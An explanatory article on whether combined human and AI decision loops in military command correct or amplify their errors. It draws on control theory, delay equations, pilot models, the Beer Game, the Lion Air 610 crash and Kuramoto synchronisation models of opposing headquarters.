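# Stability of combined human and AI decision loops in military command

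## What a decision loop is and what it means for one to be stable

A decision loop is the repeated cycle in which a military command senses a situation, interprets it, decides, acts, and senses the result. For most of history, people performed every step. Air defence was among the first fields to change, because missiles arrive too fast for unaided human judgement. In 1984 the US Army fielded the Patriot missile system, whose computer can carry an engagement from detection to launch. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since spread to other parts of the cycle. In the war in Iran, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, AI automated or advised on steps before and after anyone aims a weapon.

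A military command that uses AI combines software that can update its picture of the situation in under a second with officers who may need minutes or hours to decide. *Stability* describes whether this combination corrects its own mistakes or enlarges them. The term comes from control engineering, which is used to design thermostats and autopilots.

### One loop, from radar to missile

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, divides a Patriot engagement into four steps. The radar detects an object and the computer classifies it. The crew adds outside information and asks whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement (standing orders on when to use force) permit an attack. The next step is the decision to fire or hold. If a missile is launched, an operator can still abort it in flight. The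 next radar returns show what happened, and the cycle starts again.

The crew senses objects indirectly, through a screen that shows *tracks*. A track is the computer's running estimate of where one object is and what it is, and every later step in the loop depends on it. *Gain* is how strongly the loop responds to a given signal. A crew that fires four missiles at a faint track has a higher gain than a crew that fires one. *Delay* is the time from an event to the moment the response takes effect, including the crew's thinking time and the missile's flight time.

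Feedback occurs when the result of one decision feeds into the next. Suppose the missile misses. The track stays on the screen, the crew fires again, and the target falls. This feedback is corrective (engineers call it negative) because the response reduces the deviation that caused it. Now suppose the track was false. The radar picks up debris from the battery's own missile, the computer classifies the debris as more hostile objects, and the crew fires at those too. This feedback is self-reinforcing, or positive, because the response increases the deviation that caused it. "Negative" and "positive" describe only the direction of the effect, and a commander usually wants negative feedback.

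### Who can stop the shot

With a *human in the loop*, the system does not act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the system is running. The Patriot can run in either of the first two ways, depending on its engagement mode.

American policy draws these categories a little differently. The Pentagon's directive of January 2023, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with nobody watching. Weapons with a human in the loop roughly match the directive's "semi-autonomous" category. The wording may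 change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year.

Which arrangement is in force depends on more than the hardware. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can reportedly fly a whole attack mission by itself. Anduril marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The kill chain is the right unit for studying stability because a loop can go wrong in any link that carries information back.

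Navies faced the same choice with human subordinates long before they faced it with machines. Under *command by permission*, a subordinate asks for approval and waits for it before acting. Under *command by negation*, which Australians call command by veto, the subordinate announces an intention and may treat it as approved unless the commander countermands it. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* traces this second practice to the years between the Second World War and the 1950s, when radar, aircraft and guided weapons made it impossible for one captain to stay informed and available around the clock. Command by negation suits defensive and pre-planned actions, where response time is critical. On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, it now extends to software. Someone sets the conditions under which the Aegis combat system fires or recommends firing, and in the firing mode the system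 responds as programmed unless a person monitoring it intervenes.

US doctrine often equates command by negation with *mission command*, in which a superior states a purpose and leaves the method to subordinates. Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, objects that both decentralise execution but differ in much else. An important difference here is that command by negation requires a superior who is present, informed and quick enough to use the veto. Mission command can work with very little contact, as it could for the British captain who founded the Sydney colony in 1788 and worked for several years with almost no word from home.

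The two arrangements also fail in opposite ways when the supervisor is absent, overloaded or cut off. A battery that needs permission holds its fire, so a supervisor who is ten seconds late can cause a missed intercept. A battery under negation fires unless the supervisor stops it, so the same delay can kill a friendly pilot.

### Four ways for a loop to go wrong

A loop is stable around some settled state if, after a disturbance, it comes back to that state or at least stays near it. A small invented example shows what this requires. Suppose the computer gives every track a hostility score from 0 to 100, the battery engages anything above a threshold, and the best threshold is 60. After each watch the command reviews the results and moves the threshold. Write $e$ for the threshold's error and $k$ for the gain, the share of the error that each review removes. Then

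$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-k)\,e$$

The threshold starts at 68, eight points too cautious. With a gain $k$ of 0.5, it moves to 64, 62 and 61 and settles at 60. With a gain of 1.5, it overshoots to 56, then moves to 62 and 59, but still settles at 60. With a gain of 2.5, it moves to 48, 78 and 33, and the error grows at each step. The error shrinks only when $k$ is between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the threshold alternates between 52 and 68 forever.

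The sequence 48, 78, 33 is a **growing oscillation**, like that of a driver on ice who turns the wheel too far one way, then further the other way. The battery alternates between shooting at friendly aircraft and letting missiles through, and each correction overshoots by more than the last.

In a **runaway**, the error keeps growing in one direction. A familiar example is a microphone placed beside its own loudspeaker, where the howl builds until the amplifier reaches its limit. In the battery, a threshold that is slightly too low produces many engagements, which the command takes as proof of a heavy attack, so it lowers the threshold again. This amounts to a negative gain. With a gain of −0.5, a threshold that starts at 52 falls to 48, 42 and 33 over three reviews, and the fifth review takes it to the bottom of the scale.

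The formula cannot produce the other two kinds of trouble, because it puts no limit on how much work the loop can handle and has only one equilibrium. **Overload collapse** can happen in a telephone exchange when callers who fail to get through ring again and their repeat calls block the lines for everyone else. A command is vulnerable to the same collapse if its wrong orders create more decisions than its staff can clear.

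In a **jump between two settled states**, slow pressure has little visible effect until the loop suddenly switches to the other state, where it stays even when the pressure eases. A crew might accept nearly every recommendation for months, reject nearly every one after a single scare, and keep rejecting them after engineers have fixed the fault. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*.

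A loop that is stable in this sense can still produce bad orders. The runaway threshold stops when it reaches zero, so it is mathematically bounded, but the battery then engages every track that scores above zero. Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. Suppose 1,000 tracks cross the radar's field each day, five of them are hostile, and the computer flags all five along with 2 per cent of the rest. It then makes about 25 recommendations a day, and about 20 of them would kill the wrong people. Those numbers stay steady from day to day. Feedback can only remove error that the command measures, so if nobody counts the false recommendations, nothing in the loop reduces them.

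### Telling an error from an instability

A disaster does not by itself show that the loop was unstable. One wrong shot is an error, but it is evidence of instability only if its consequences fed back and changed the decisions that came next.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a case that fails this test. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire. Every input had agreed, but the conclusion was false, and the fire went to the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and a radio call revealed the mistake. The account does not describe this mistake leading to another, so it is not evidence that the loop was unstable.

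Hawley reports that after a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado in 2003, units put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any engagement. A second Patriot unit then destroyed a US Navy F-18 while following that modified procedure. The response to the first fratricide (an attack on one's own or allied forces) thus helped set the conditions for the second.

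A stable loop can also pass the test, because a crew that learns from a mistake changes its next decisions too. To tell whether the loop is unstable, one has to check whether the change made later errors smaller or larger. Repeated mistakes alone are even weaker evidence of instability, because two batteries running the same faulty software can make the same mistake on the same day with no feedback between them.

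### Boyd's cycle and Brehmer's objection

The best-known military account of a decision loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who named its steps *observe, orient, decide, act*, or OODA. Most of the detail in his diagram, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, is in orientation, where new information is combined with previous experience, cultural traditions and genetic heritage. Feedback runs from decision and action back to observation. Links marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation straight to action, so a practised crew can act without a separate decision. In the popular version, the four steps simply form a ring, and the side that completes it faster wins.

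The diagram has arrows but no durations. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer raised a similar objection, which *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) takes up. Simpson and colleagues write that the OODA loop may be sound as a theory of winning and losing, but as a model of command it leaves out planning, the criteria for stopping, and delays, and so puts too much weight on speed. Brehmer's revision, the Dynamic OODA loop, makes the separate functions of command explicit and includes the delays.

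*Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (Lu, Ma and Wang, 2022) adds up the time a force spends on each of the four steps and argues that units which judge and decide quickly will take the initiative. The sum has no separate term for the delay between an action and the first sign of its effect. Suppose a crew decides every 10 seconds and the result of a shot takes 60 seconds to appear. The crew makes six decisions before it learns anything from the first. If software cuts the cycle to 2 seconds, the crew makes thirty decisions before it sees that result, which still takes 60 seconds to appear.

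Speed is valuable against an incoming missile, and Brehmer's objection does not contradict that. The objection applies when a command makes decisions faster without learning their results any sooner. Simpson and colleagues expect AI to make this tempting. They warn that a command could fail to recognise an unexpected event and keep recommending actions rapidly. Their argument is theoretical and is not based on an experiment.

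### Whether command is a control system at all

Some students of command would reject describing it as a loop. In RAND's *Command Concepts*, Builder, Bankes and Nordin hold that the qualities of commanders and their ideas matter more to a theory of command than their computers and communications do. If they are right, a diagram of information flows leaves out the more important part. Ramos makes a related point about close combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier needs judgement to tell the difference, which Ramos considers different in kind from computation. Simpson and colleagues, who build a feedback model themselves, concede that turning a strategist's rules of thumb into metrics for an AI may be infeasible.

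The doubt is reasonable because a control model needs a quantity to measure, a value to aim for, and a fairly steady rule connecting the two. A general deciding whether to open a second front has none of these, and may change the aim halfway through. An air defence battery has much more to measure, such as scores, thresholds, queues and response times in seconds. Lu and colleagues describe military loops as nested, with the short firing cycle of a close-range weapon inside the longer cycle of its unit. The case for control mathematics is strongest in the short inner cycles and weakens at each higher level. At the top, a general can use the models only to decide what to ask, such as how late the reports of results are.

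Some criticism of Boyd's OODA loop keeps the idea of feedback. Bryant (2003), writing for Canada's defence research agency, argued that the loop is outdated as a model of how people decide. In his replacement, the commander compares two mental pictures, one of the situation as the plan conceives it and one of the situation as it is, and adapts to the difference. This is still a corrective loop, with a person's understanding in place of the thermostat's reading. It cannot check the plan's purpose, so a battery can hold its threshold exactly where a commander wanted it, watch after watch, even if the commander was wrong about the war.

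## Delay: how late corrections cause oscillation

A correction that would settle a loop if it took effect immediately can make the loop oscillate if it is delayed. This happens because the human or AI making the correction responds to an old error that earlier corrections have already begun to remove, and so corrects it again. The higher the gain, the less delay a loop can tolerate, and for the simplest loop the maximum delay can be calculated exactly.

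### The delay equation

Let $x$ be the error, $k$ the gain and $d$ the delay. Suppose a command corrects continuously, in proportion to the error as it stood $d$ minutes ago:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-d)$$

The gain $k$ is now a rate. At a gain of 0.5 per minute, the command corrects at a pace that would, in one minute, remove half the error it sees. Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly at any gain. With a delay $d$, the error's behavior depends on the product $kd$, which is the ratio of the correction applied during one delay to the error that prompted it. At $kd = 1$, the command has applied a correction as large as the error before it sees any result.

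The error can shrink without overshooting if it decays smoothly as $x = e^{-rt}$. Substituting this into the equation gives $k = re^{-rd}$. The right-hand side is largest at $r = 1/d$, where it equals $1/(ed)$, so smooth decay is possible only when $kd$ is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37. Above that value, the error crosses zero and swings back.

Substituting a steady wave, $x = \cos \omega t$, into the equation gives the border between swings that die out and swings that grow. The smallest delay at which the two sides match is a quarter of a cycle, with $\omega = k$, so the border is at $kd = \pi/2$, or about 1.57, and a full swing takes four times the delay. The correction is then strongest just as the error passes through zero, and pushes it out the other side. When $kd$ is larger than this, each swing is larger than the one before.

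Suppose again that the battery's threshold should be 60 but has stood at 68 for some time, and that the command starts adjusting it with a gain of 0.5 per minute. If corrections take effect after 2 minutes, $kd$ is 1. The threshold drops to 56 after four minutes, climbs to 62 after about nine, dips to 59 after about thirteen and then settles. If the crew applies the same rule but corrections take 4 minutes, $kd$ is 2. The threshold drops to 48 after six minutes, climbs to 77 after about fourteen and drops to 37 after twenty-one. At this gain, the threshold overshoots once the delay exceeds 44 seconds, and the swings grow once it exceeds 3.1 minutes.

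### Reviews at intervals

Most commands review at intervals. Suppose the command reads the error every $T$ minutes and holds the same rate of correction until the next reading. Then

$$x_{n+1} = (1-kT)\,x_n$$

This is the earlier threshold formula, with $kT$ as the share of the error that each review removes, so the limit of 2 applies to $kT$. At a gain of 0.5 per minute, the threshold settles if the command reviews it every three minutes, but its swings grow if the command reviews it every five. Each reading is current when the command takes it, but the command keeps correcting from that reading long after it is out of date.

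The limit tightens further when results arrive several reviews late. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) gives the exact bound: if each review removes a share $g$ of the error as it stood $m$ reviews earlier, the loop is stable only while $g$ stays below $2\sin\left(\pi/(4m+2)\right)$.

| Reviews by which results are late | Largest stable gain per review |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
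| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.05 |

The last two rows quantify Brehmer's objection to Boyd's cycle for the crew that waits 60 seconds for results. The crew decides every 10 seconds without software and every 2 seconds with it. With software, it must make each correction about a fifth as strong. The total rate at which it can safely correct barely changes, because the 60-second wait determines that rate.

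Itkin derived the bound for groups of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in which a checker corrects the others' claims some rounds late. In a simulation that capped the strength of each correction, oscillation began where the formula predicted, to within the spacing of the test points. The results with real language models were less clear. In an exploratory analysis, five of six models showed larger swings in error at the longer lag when an outside program computed the corrections. In a separate study of 400 factual questions, the models declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether the swings had grown or shrunk. The bound is proved for the equation, but whether the equation describes teams of AI agents remains open.

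### Pilots and the crossover model

Aviation has the best measurements of people inside a fast loop. The control engineer Duane McRuer found that pilots adapt to the aircraft they fly, pushing harder on a sluggish one and more gently on a lively one, so that pilot and aircraft together behave much the same each time. Tohidi and Yildiz (2020), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, write McRuer's *crossover model* as

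$$Y(s) = \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-\tau s}}{s}$$

In this notation, dividing by $s$ means accumulating over time and $e^{-\tau s}$ means waiting $\tau$ seconds. The aircraft moves at a rate equal to $\omega_c$ times the error the pilot saw $\tau$ seconds ago. This is the delay equation again, with $\omega_c$ as the gain. Engineers call $\omega_c$ the crossover frequency, because the pilot and aircraft together track movements below this frequency well and those above it poorly.

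The *phase margin*, $\pi/2 - \omega_c\tau$, measures how much more lag the loop can take before its oscillations stop dying down. For a joystick task, Tohidi and Yildiz use an average delay $\tau$ of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency $\omega_c$ of 4.5 radians per second. Their product, 1.35, leaves a margin of 0.22 radians, or about 13 degrees, which another 0.05 seconds of delay would use up.

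With the delay still at 0.3 seconds, a pilot who raised the gain from 4.5 to 5.5 would also cross the stability limit. Tohidi and Yildiz note that people tend to make high-gain inputs when a task demands more attention, and that this can produce *pilot-induced oscillation*, a sustained swing caused by an abnormal coupling between pilot and aircraft. The term is slightly misleading, since the same inputs might be harmless in an aircraft that responded sooner.

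### An adaptive machine inside the pilot's loop

In the crossover model, only the human adapts. In *model reference adaptive control*, the machine adapts too. A flight computer stores a mathematical model of how the aircraft should respond, compares the aircraft's actual response with it, and keeps adjusting its own gains to reduce the difference. The pilot steers the aircraft as the computer makes these adjustments, so the computer's control loop sits inside the pilot's.

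In *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*, Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues (2018) work out when the two loops are stable together. They prove that the gap between the aircraft and the reference model stays bounded whatever the pilot does. But the pilot's commands also drive the reference model, so a pilot who reacts late can make both the model and the aircraft oscillate more and more widely. An engineer who monitored only the gap could miss the problem.

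Their first limit is on the pilot's steady gain, which is the size of the command a pilot eventually gives for a constant error of one unit. If this gain is above 1, some reaction delay will make the system unstable, however well the engineers designed the inner loop. Stability at every delay requires a gain below 1, but that isn't sufficient, so the designer must also check the response at each frequency. In their example, gains of 0.5 and 0.95 passed this check and 1.05 failed.

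Above a gain of 1, stability depends on how long the delay is. In a simulated Boeing 747 at 40,000 feet, the system settled with a pilot delay of 0.2 seconds and diverged with a delay of 0.5 seconds. At the longer delay, a slightly less brisk pilot made it stable again. Yucelen and colleagues also varied how strongly the design penalised movement of the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down. The system could be stable at low and high penalties but unstable in between, and this unstable range widened as the delay grew. An engineer who made the machine gentler in small steps could therefore turn a safe design into an unsafe one.

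No people took part in that work. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (Eraslan and Yildiz, 2020) derived a similar limit for a drone with flexible arms, again in simulation. The experiments with human operators tested something narrower. Tohidi and Yildiz wanted to know whether their mathematical model of a pilot behaved like real people, so they had eleven students follow a moving target on a laptop screen with a joystick, and changed the simulated machine's response partway through. The model's average deviation from the students was −0.007, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.032 to 0.019. For comparison, the target moved in overlapping waves of amplitude 0.2.

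An average near zero is a weak test because deviations in opposite directions cancel. The model's track almost always stayed between the students' highest and lowest, which is better evidence. But the machine had no adaptive controller, and nobody lengthened the delay to find where control failed. In *Set-theoretic model reference adaptive control for performance guarantees in human-in-the-Loop systems*, Koru, Doğan and colleagues (2020) paired human commands with an adaptive controller in a simulator. They wanted to show that people trained only on simple dynamics could handle complex ones, and they call the results preliminary.

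Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, report that several flight tests showed unfavourable interactions between pilots and adaptive controllers, which is some reason to take the limits seriously. They also report that such controllers are still uncommon where a pilot is in the loop. Their own model, in which pilot and machine both adapt, is provably well behaved up to some maximum delay, but the theorem does not give a general figure for that maximum.

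### AI agents that retune the controller

An AI agent can change more than a controller's gains, but its changes take time. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) treats a language model's response time as an ordinary control delay and a failed call as a lost message. Du and Chan favour using the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts the goals and limits of a fast controller with proven stability. Most such systems still lack a formal stability proof, which they call the field's central open problem.

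In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model proposed actions for controlling a water tank and a forecasting model checked them, with each cycle taking 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. That delay hardly matters to a staff that deliberates for an hour, but it is a long time in missile defence. A more capable model may cause fewer anomalies, but it does not necessarily shorten the delay in correcting them, which depends on the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls this delay *control lag* and defines it as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and getting a corrective signal to the model.

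Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, ask what happens when an agent retunes a controller, or switches between controllers, while the loop is running. Each controller may be stable alone. The combination is certain to be stable if

$$\gamma > a + \beta\tau + \frac{\ln \nu}{T_s}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which the loop's error decays while its settings stay fixed. Retuning reduces that rate by $a$, and the total delay $\tau$ reduces it by $\beta\tau$. The last term accounts for switching, where $\nu$ is the factor by which one switch can enlarge the measured error and $T_s$ is the average time between switches. The full condition, which Eslami and Yu call a *stability budget*, has further terms for agents that rearrange the system or revise its goals.

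The total delay $\tau$ is the sum of the delays from sensing, reasoning, calling other software and changing mode. In an invented example, $\gamma$ is 0.5 per minute, retuning subtracts 0.1, and each minute of delay subtracts 0.05. With a total delay of 4 minutes, 0.2 remains for switching. If a switch can double the error, the agent must wait an average of 3.5 minutes between switches. With 6 minutes of delay it must wait 7, and with 8 minutes nothing remains, so the theorem gives no guarantee at any rate of switching.

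The condition is deliberately conservative, so a loop that violates it may still be stable. Its constants are also hard to estimate for a language model. The accompanying simulation is less convincing than the theorems. Eslami and Yu report that a threshold chosen by a language model caused rapid, destabilising switching between two sound controllers, but under the equations they print, the system crosses the threshold once and then settles.

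If different agents control the retuning, the delay and the switching, no single agent can verify that the sum meets the condition. The same would hold for a headquarters where one office sets thresholds, another changes engagement modes and a contractor updates the software.

### The beer game

The best-documented oscillation among people who make slower decisions comes from a management exercise called the Beer Distribution Game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes four players who run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides only how much to order from the next one up the chain. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive, and a small change in what customers buy turns into large swings at the factory, known as the *bullwhip effect*.

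John Sterman's 1989 paper, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analyzed games in which customers bought 4 cases of beer a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Although demand changed only once, factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and the teams' costs were about ten times those of a well-tuned ordering rule. Sterman fitted a simple rule to the players' orders and found that the players took account of only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

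Suppose a player in a stock-ordering game is 12 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If the player counts all the cases already on order, they order 12 and stop. If they count only a third of those cases, they order 12, 8, 5 and 4 in successive weeks, so 29 cases are on the way before the first delivery arrives. The resulting surplus leads them to cut orders, and stock falls again. A brigade that asks for reinforcements, sees none arrive and asks again can make the same mistake.

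Croson and Donohue's 2006 experiments, which *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises, showed that sharing inventory data along the supply chain reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), language models playing the game also produced the effect, partly through short-sighted ordering, although their decisions were steadier than those of human players. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* reports, however, that such agents can order differently from one run to the next even when demand and stocks are identical.

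### Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's accident investigators traced the sequence of events to a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, falsely indicating that the aircraft was close to a stall. This triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

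One MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under 10 seconds. The captain countered with the trim switch on the control column, which stopped MCAS. Five seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS started again because the sensor reading was still high. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The nose-down trim built up until the crew could no longer hold the aircraft.

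The swings resulted from two controllers with incompatible targets, not from late corrections, although they resemble those of the delay equation. The crew corrected promptly and in the right direction, but using the trim switch could not change the false reading that drove the software. The five-second pause made each correction look successful for a moment. Once the crew removed less trim than MCAS added, the alternation became a drift in one direction. If MCAS adds 2.5 degrees per cycle and the crew removes 2, five cycles leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees further towards a dive.

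The previous evening, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, trimmed by hand and landed at their destination. The opposing corrections stopped once the software could no longer move the stabiliser, which is strong evidence that the interaction between software and crew, and not either pilot's handling alone, was sustaining them.

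### What carries over to command

A pilot corrects a continuous error several times a second and can undo almost any single input, whereas a headquarters may issue three important orders in a day, each a choice between distinct actions. The periodic-review equation can model separate decisions, but oscillations grow only through repeated corrections. With a gain of 0.5 per minute and a 4-minute delay, the swings take about seven reversals, or some 50 minutes, to grow tenfold, and many engagements end before then.

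When actions are irreversible, the first overshoot matters more than the long-run trend. With a 2-minute delay, the battery's threshold was mathematically stable, but it fell from 68 to 56 before settling at 60. A friendly aircraft with a score of 58 could be shot down during that dip. The equation assumes that a later correction can cancel an earlier one, which is false once a missile has hit its target or when a ceasefire order comes too late, as it did aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024. For lethal decisions, the stricter limit of $kd = 1/e$ is the better guide.

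People can also anticipate, which the basic equation leaves out. An officer who knows that reports are late may wait for them. Tohidi and Yildiz's mathematical model of a pilot predicts the aircraft's state 0.3 seconds ahead from commands already given, and the students' tracks were close to the model's. Beer-game players, who faced delays of weeks, mostly failed to allow for orders they had placed themselves. A staff officer is probably more like the beer-game players, because results come back slowly and mixed with the effects of other people's orders. Drills that repeat the same situation many times, like those air defence crews run, may help officers anticipate more as the pilot model does.

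There is almost no direct evidence of oscillation in a working headquarters. The measurements come from joystick tasks, flight tests and a management game, and nobody appears to have estimated a real staff's gain and delay from its record of orders. The Patriot units that put their launchers on standby in 2003 are not an example of oscillation, because they changed course only once, toward caution.

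The theory predicts how an oscillation caused by delay would appear in the records. Near the stability limit, each full cycle lasts between four and five times the delay. If reports reach a headquarters six hours late and that delay is causing its reversals, its orders should swing from one extreme to the other and back about once a day.

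## Synchronisation: when human and machine decision cycles fall out of step

The delay equation describes a single loop whose error should shrink to zero. Much of a headquarters' work never settles in this way. The staff repeatedly collect reports, brief the commander and issue orders, in several cycles of different lengths. Military organisations call the dominant cycle the *battle-rhythm*, as Kalloniatis, Macleod and La (2009) note in *Process versus Battle-Rhythm*. For this kind of work, stability means that the cycles stay in step.

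### The Kuramoto model

The standard mathematical model of cycles that influence one another comes from the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto. Each decision-maker is a point moving round a circle. In the military version, one lap is one pass through Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle, and the point's angle, or *phase*, shows how far through the cycle the decision-maker has got. Each point has a natural speed. It also speeds up when those it communicates with are ahead of it and slows down when they are behind:

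$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j k_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the phase of decision-maker $i$, $\omega_i$ is its natural speed, and the *coupling* $k_{ij}$ is how strongly $i$ adjusts to $j$. The pull is strongest when two decision-makers are a quarter of a cycle apart, then weakens to zero at half a cycle.

For a machine and a staff, let $p$ be the machine's lead. The machine slows by $k_m \sin p$ and the staff speed up by $k_s \sin p$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

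$$\frac{dp}{dt} = D - K\sin p$$

where $D$ is the difference between their natural speeds and $K = k_m + k_s$ is the total coupling. The lead stays constant when $\sin p = D/K$. A sine cannot exceed 1, so the pair can lock only if $D$ is at most $K$. If $D$ is larger, even the strongest pull is too weak, and the machine laps the staff again and again. Engineers call this *slipping*. Each lap takes $2\pi/\sqrt{D^2-K^2}$.

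### A ten-minute staff and a one-minute machine

In a hypothetical command, the staff take 10 minutes to complete a decision cycle and the software takes 1. Their speeds are 0.63 and 6.28 radians per minute, so $D$ is about 5.65. Without coupling, the software gains a full cycle on the staff every 67 seconds. An officer who approves a strike at minute 10 using information from minute 0 is approving a recommendation that the software has since revised ten times.

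The machine gains a full cycle on the staff every 2.4 minutes when $K$ is 5, and every 8 minutes when $K$ is 5.6. In the second case, it stays between an eighth and three-eighths of a cycle ahead for about 7 minutes, and the pair look locked. It then gains the other three-quarters of a cycle in less than a minute. A staff close to the threshold could therefore seem to be keeping up until shortly before they fell a whole cycle behind.

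A lock has a cost too, because the pair must settle on a common speed:

$$\omega_{\text{common}} = \frac{k_s\,\omega_m + k_m\,\omega_s}{K}$$

If only the machine adjusts, it slows to a 10-minute cycle and its speed is wasted. If only the staff adjust, they must do 10 minutes' work in 1. If both adjust equally, the cycle takes 1 minute 49 seconds, so the staff must still work at more than five times their natural pace. The equation does not limit how fast people can think, so synchronisation that it allows may be impossible in a real operations room.

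In the basic model, every lap also counts as a loss of step, which is too strict. Software that runs ten passes and reports after the tenth stays in step with the staff at a ratio of ten to one. Slipping is harmful when officers act on the results of one pass while the machine acts on those of another.

*Stochastic Non-Linear Influence in Synchronisation Dynamics* (Gallant, Roberts and Kalloniatis, 2026) simulates 300 decision-makers who keep in step with one another while an outsider, running at a fixed speed, nudges them at random. The outsider resembles a machine that sets the pace without waiting for anyone. When it ran too fast, the group stayed synchronised and did not respond to it. A slower outsider could shift the whole group's speed. Although the model was built to study social influence, it suggests that software running slightly faster than a staff may influence them more than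 software running much faster.

### Trying to stay ahead of an opponent

Most of the military work on this model comes from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model* (Kalloniatis and Zuparic, 2015) models two opposing headquarters, Blue and Red. Members of each side try to stay in step with their colleagues and a chosen angle ahead of their opponents. Physicists call this angle *frustration*, and the model with such angles is the Kuramoto-Sakaguchi model.

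Suppose Blue aims to be $\phi$ ahead and Red aims to be $\psi$ ahead. If each side is internally in step and both respond to each other equally strongly, their equation for Blue's lead $p$ simplifies to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = D - K\cos\left(\frac{\phi+\psi}{2}\right)\sin\left(p-\frac{\phi-\psi}{2}\right)$$

This is the two-party equation with a weaker coupling. The further ahead the two sides aim in total, the smaller the cosine and the smaller the speed difference needed to break the lock. If both aim a quarter of a cycle ahead, the cosine is zero and any speed difference breaks the lock.

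In the main example, each side had 21 members. Blue was a hierarchy, while Red was a random network that was slightly faster and did not try to lead. Blue did best by aiming 148 degrees ahead of Red, which gave it an actual lead of only 57 degrees, about a sixth of a cycle. Aiming further ahead reduced the lead. When Blue aimed about 171 degrees ahead, the lock failed and Blue first slipped behind Red, which gave Red the advantage for part of each cycle.

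Members of the same side can also fall out of step with each other. Kalloniatis and Zuparic had each side aim to be 45 degrees ahead of the other and raised the coupling between them. The Red members facing Blue stayed in step with their opponents, while the rest of Red drifted out of step with those members and with one another. Similarly, a headquarters' front-line cells could fall out of step with its planners if they follow the enemy's every move.

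Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, added a neutral third network, Green, to the opposing Blue and Red. Green does not try to lead anyone. Their example is Afghan society between the coalition and the Taliban. At one coupling strength, the three networks held a steady arrangement until Blue aimed 107 degrees ahead of Red, then had none between 107 and 156 degrees. Above 156 degrees a steady arrangement returned, but with Blue behind Green. Blue's most extreme leads over Red occurred in this region, so a command watching only its opponent would have missed that the neutral party was now ahead.

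### Decision cycles joined to combat

A lead in phase matters only if it affects the fighting. In Frederick Lanchester's equations, from the First World War, each side's rate of loss is proportional to the other side's numbers. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each side's firepower by two factors between 0 and 1. The first is the side's *coherence*, which is 1 when all its members are at the same phase. The second is $(1+\sin p)/2$, where $p$ is the side's lead. This second factor is 1/2 for a side level with its opponent, 1 for a side a quarter of a cycle ahead, and 0 for a side a quarter of a cycle behind, which therefore does no damage.

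In two runs, both sides started with 2,100 units and the same weapons. When Blue aimed 45 degrees ahead and Red aimed 30, the lock held and Blue won. When both aimed 90 degrees ahead, the lock failed, as the cosine predicts, and the advantage swung back and forth. Red won because its slightly higher speed gave it the first lead, when the most units remained to be destroyed.

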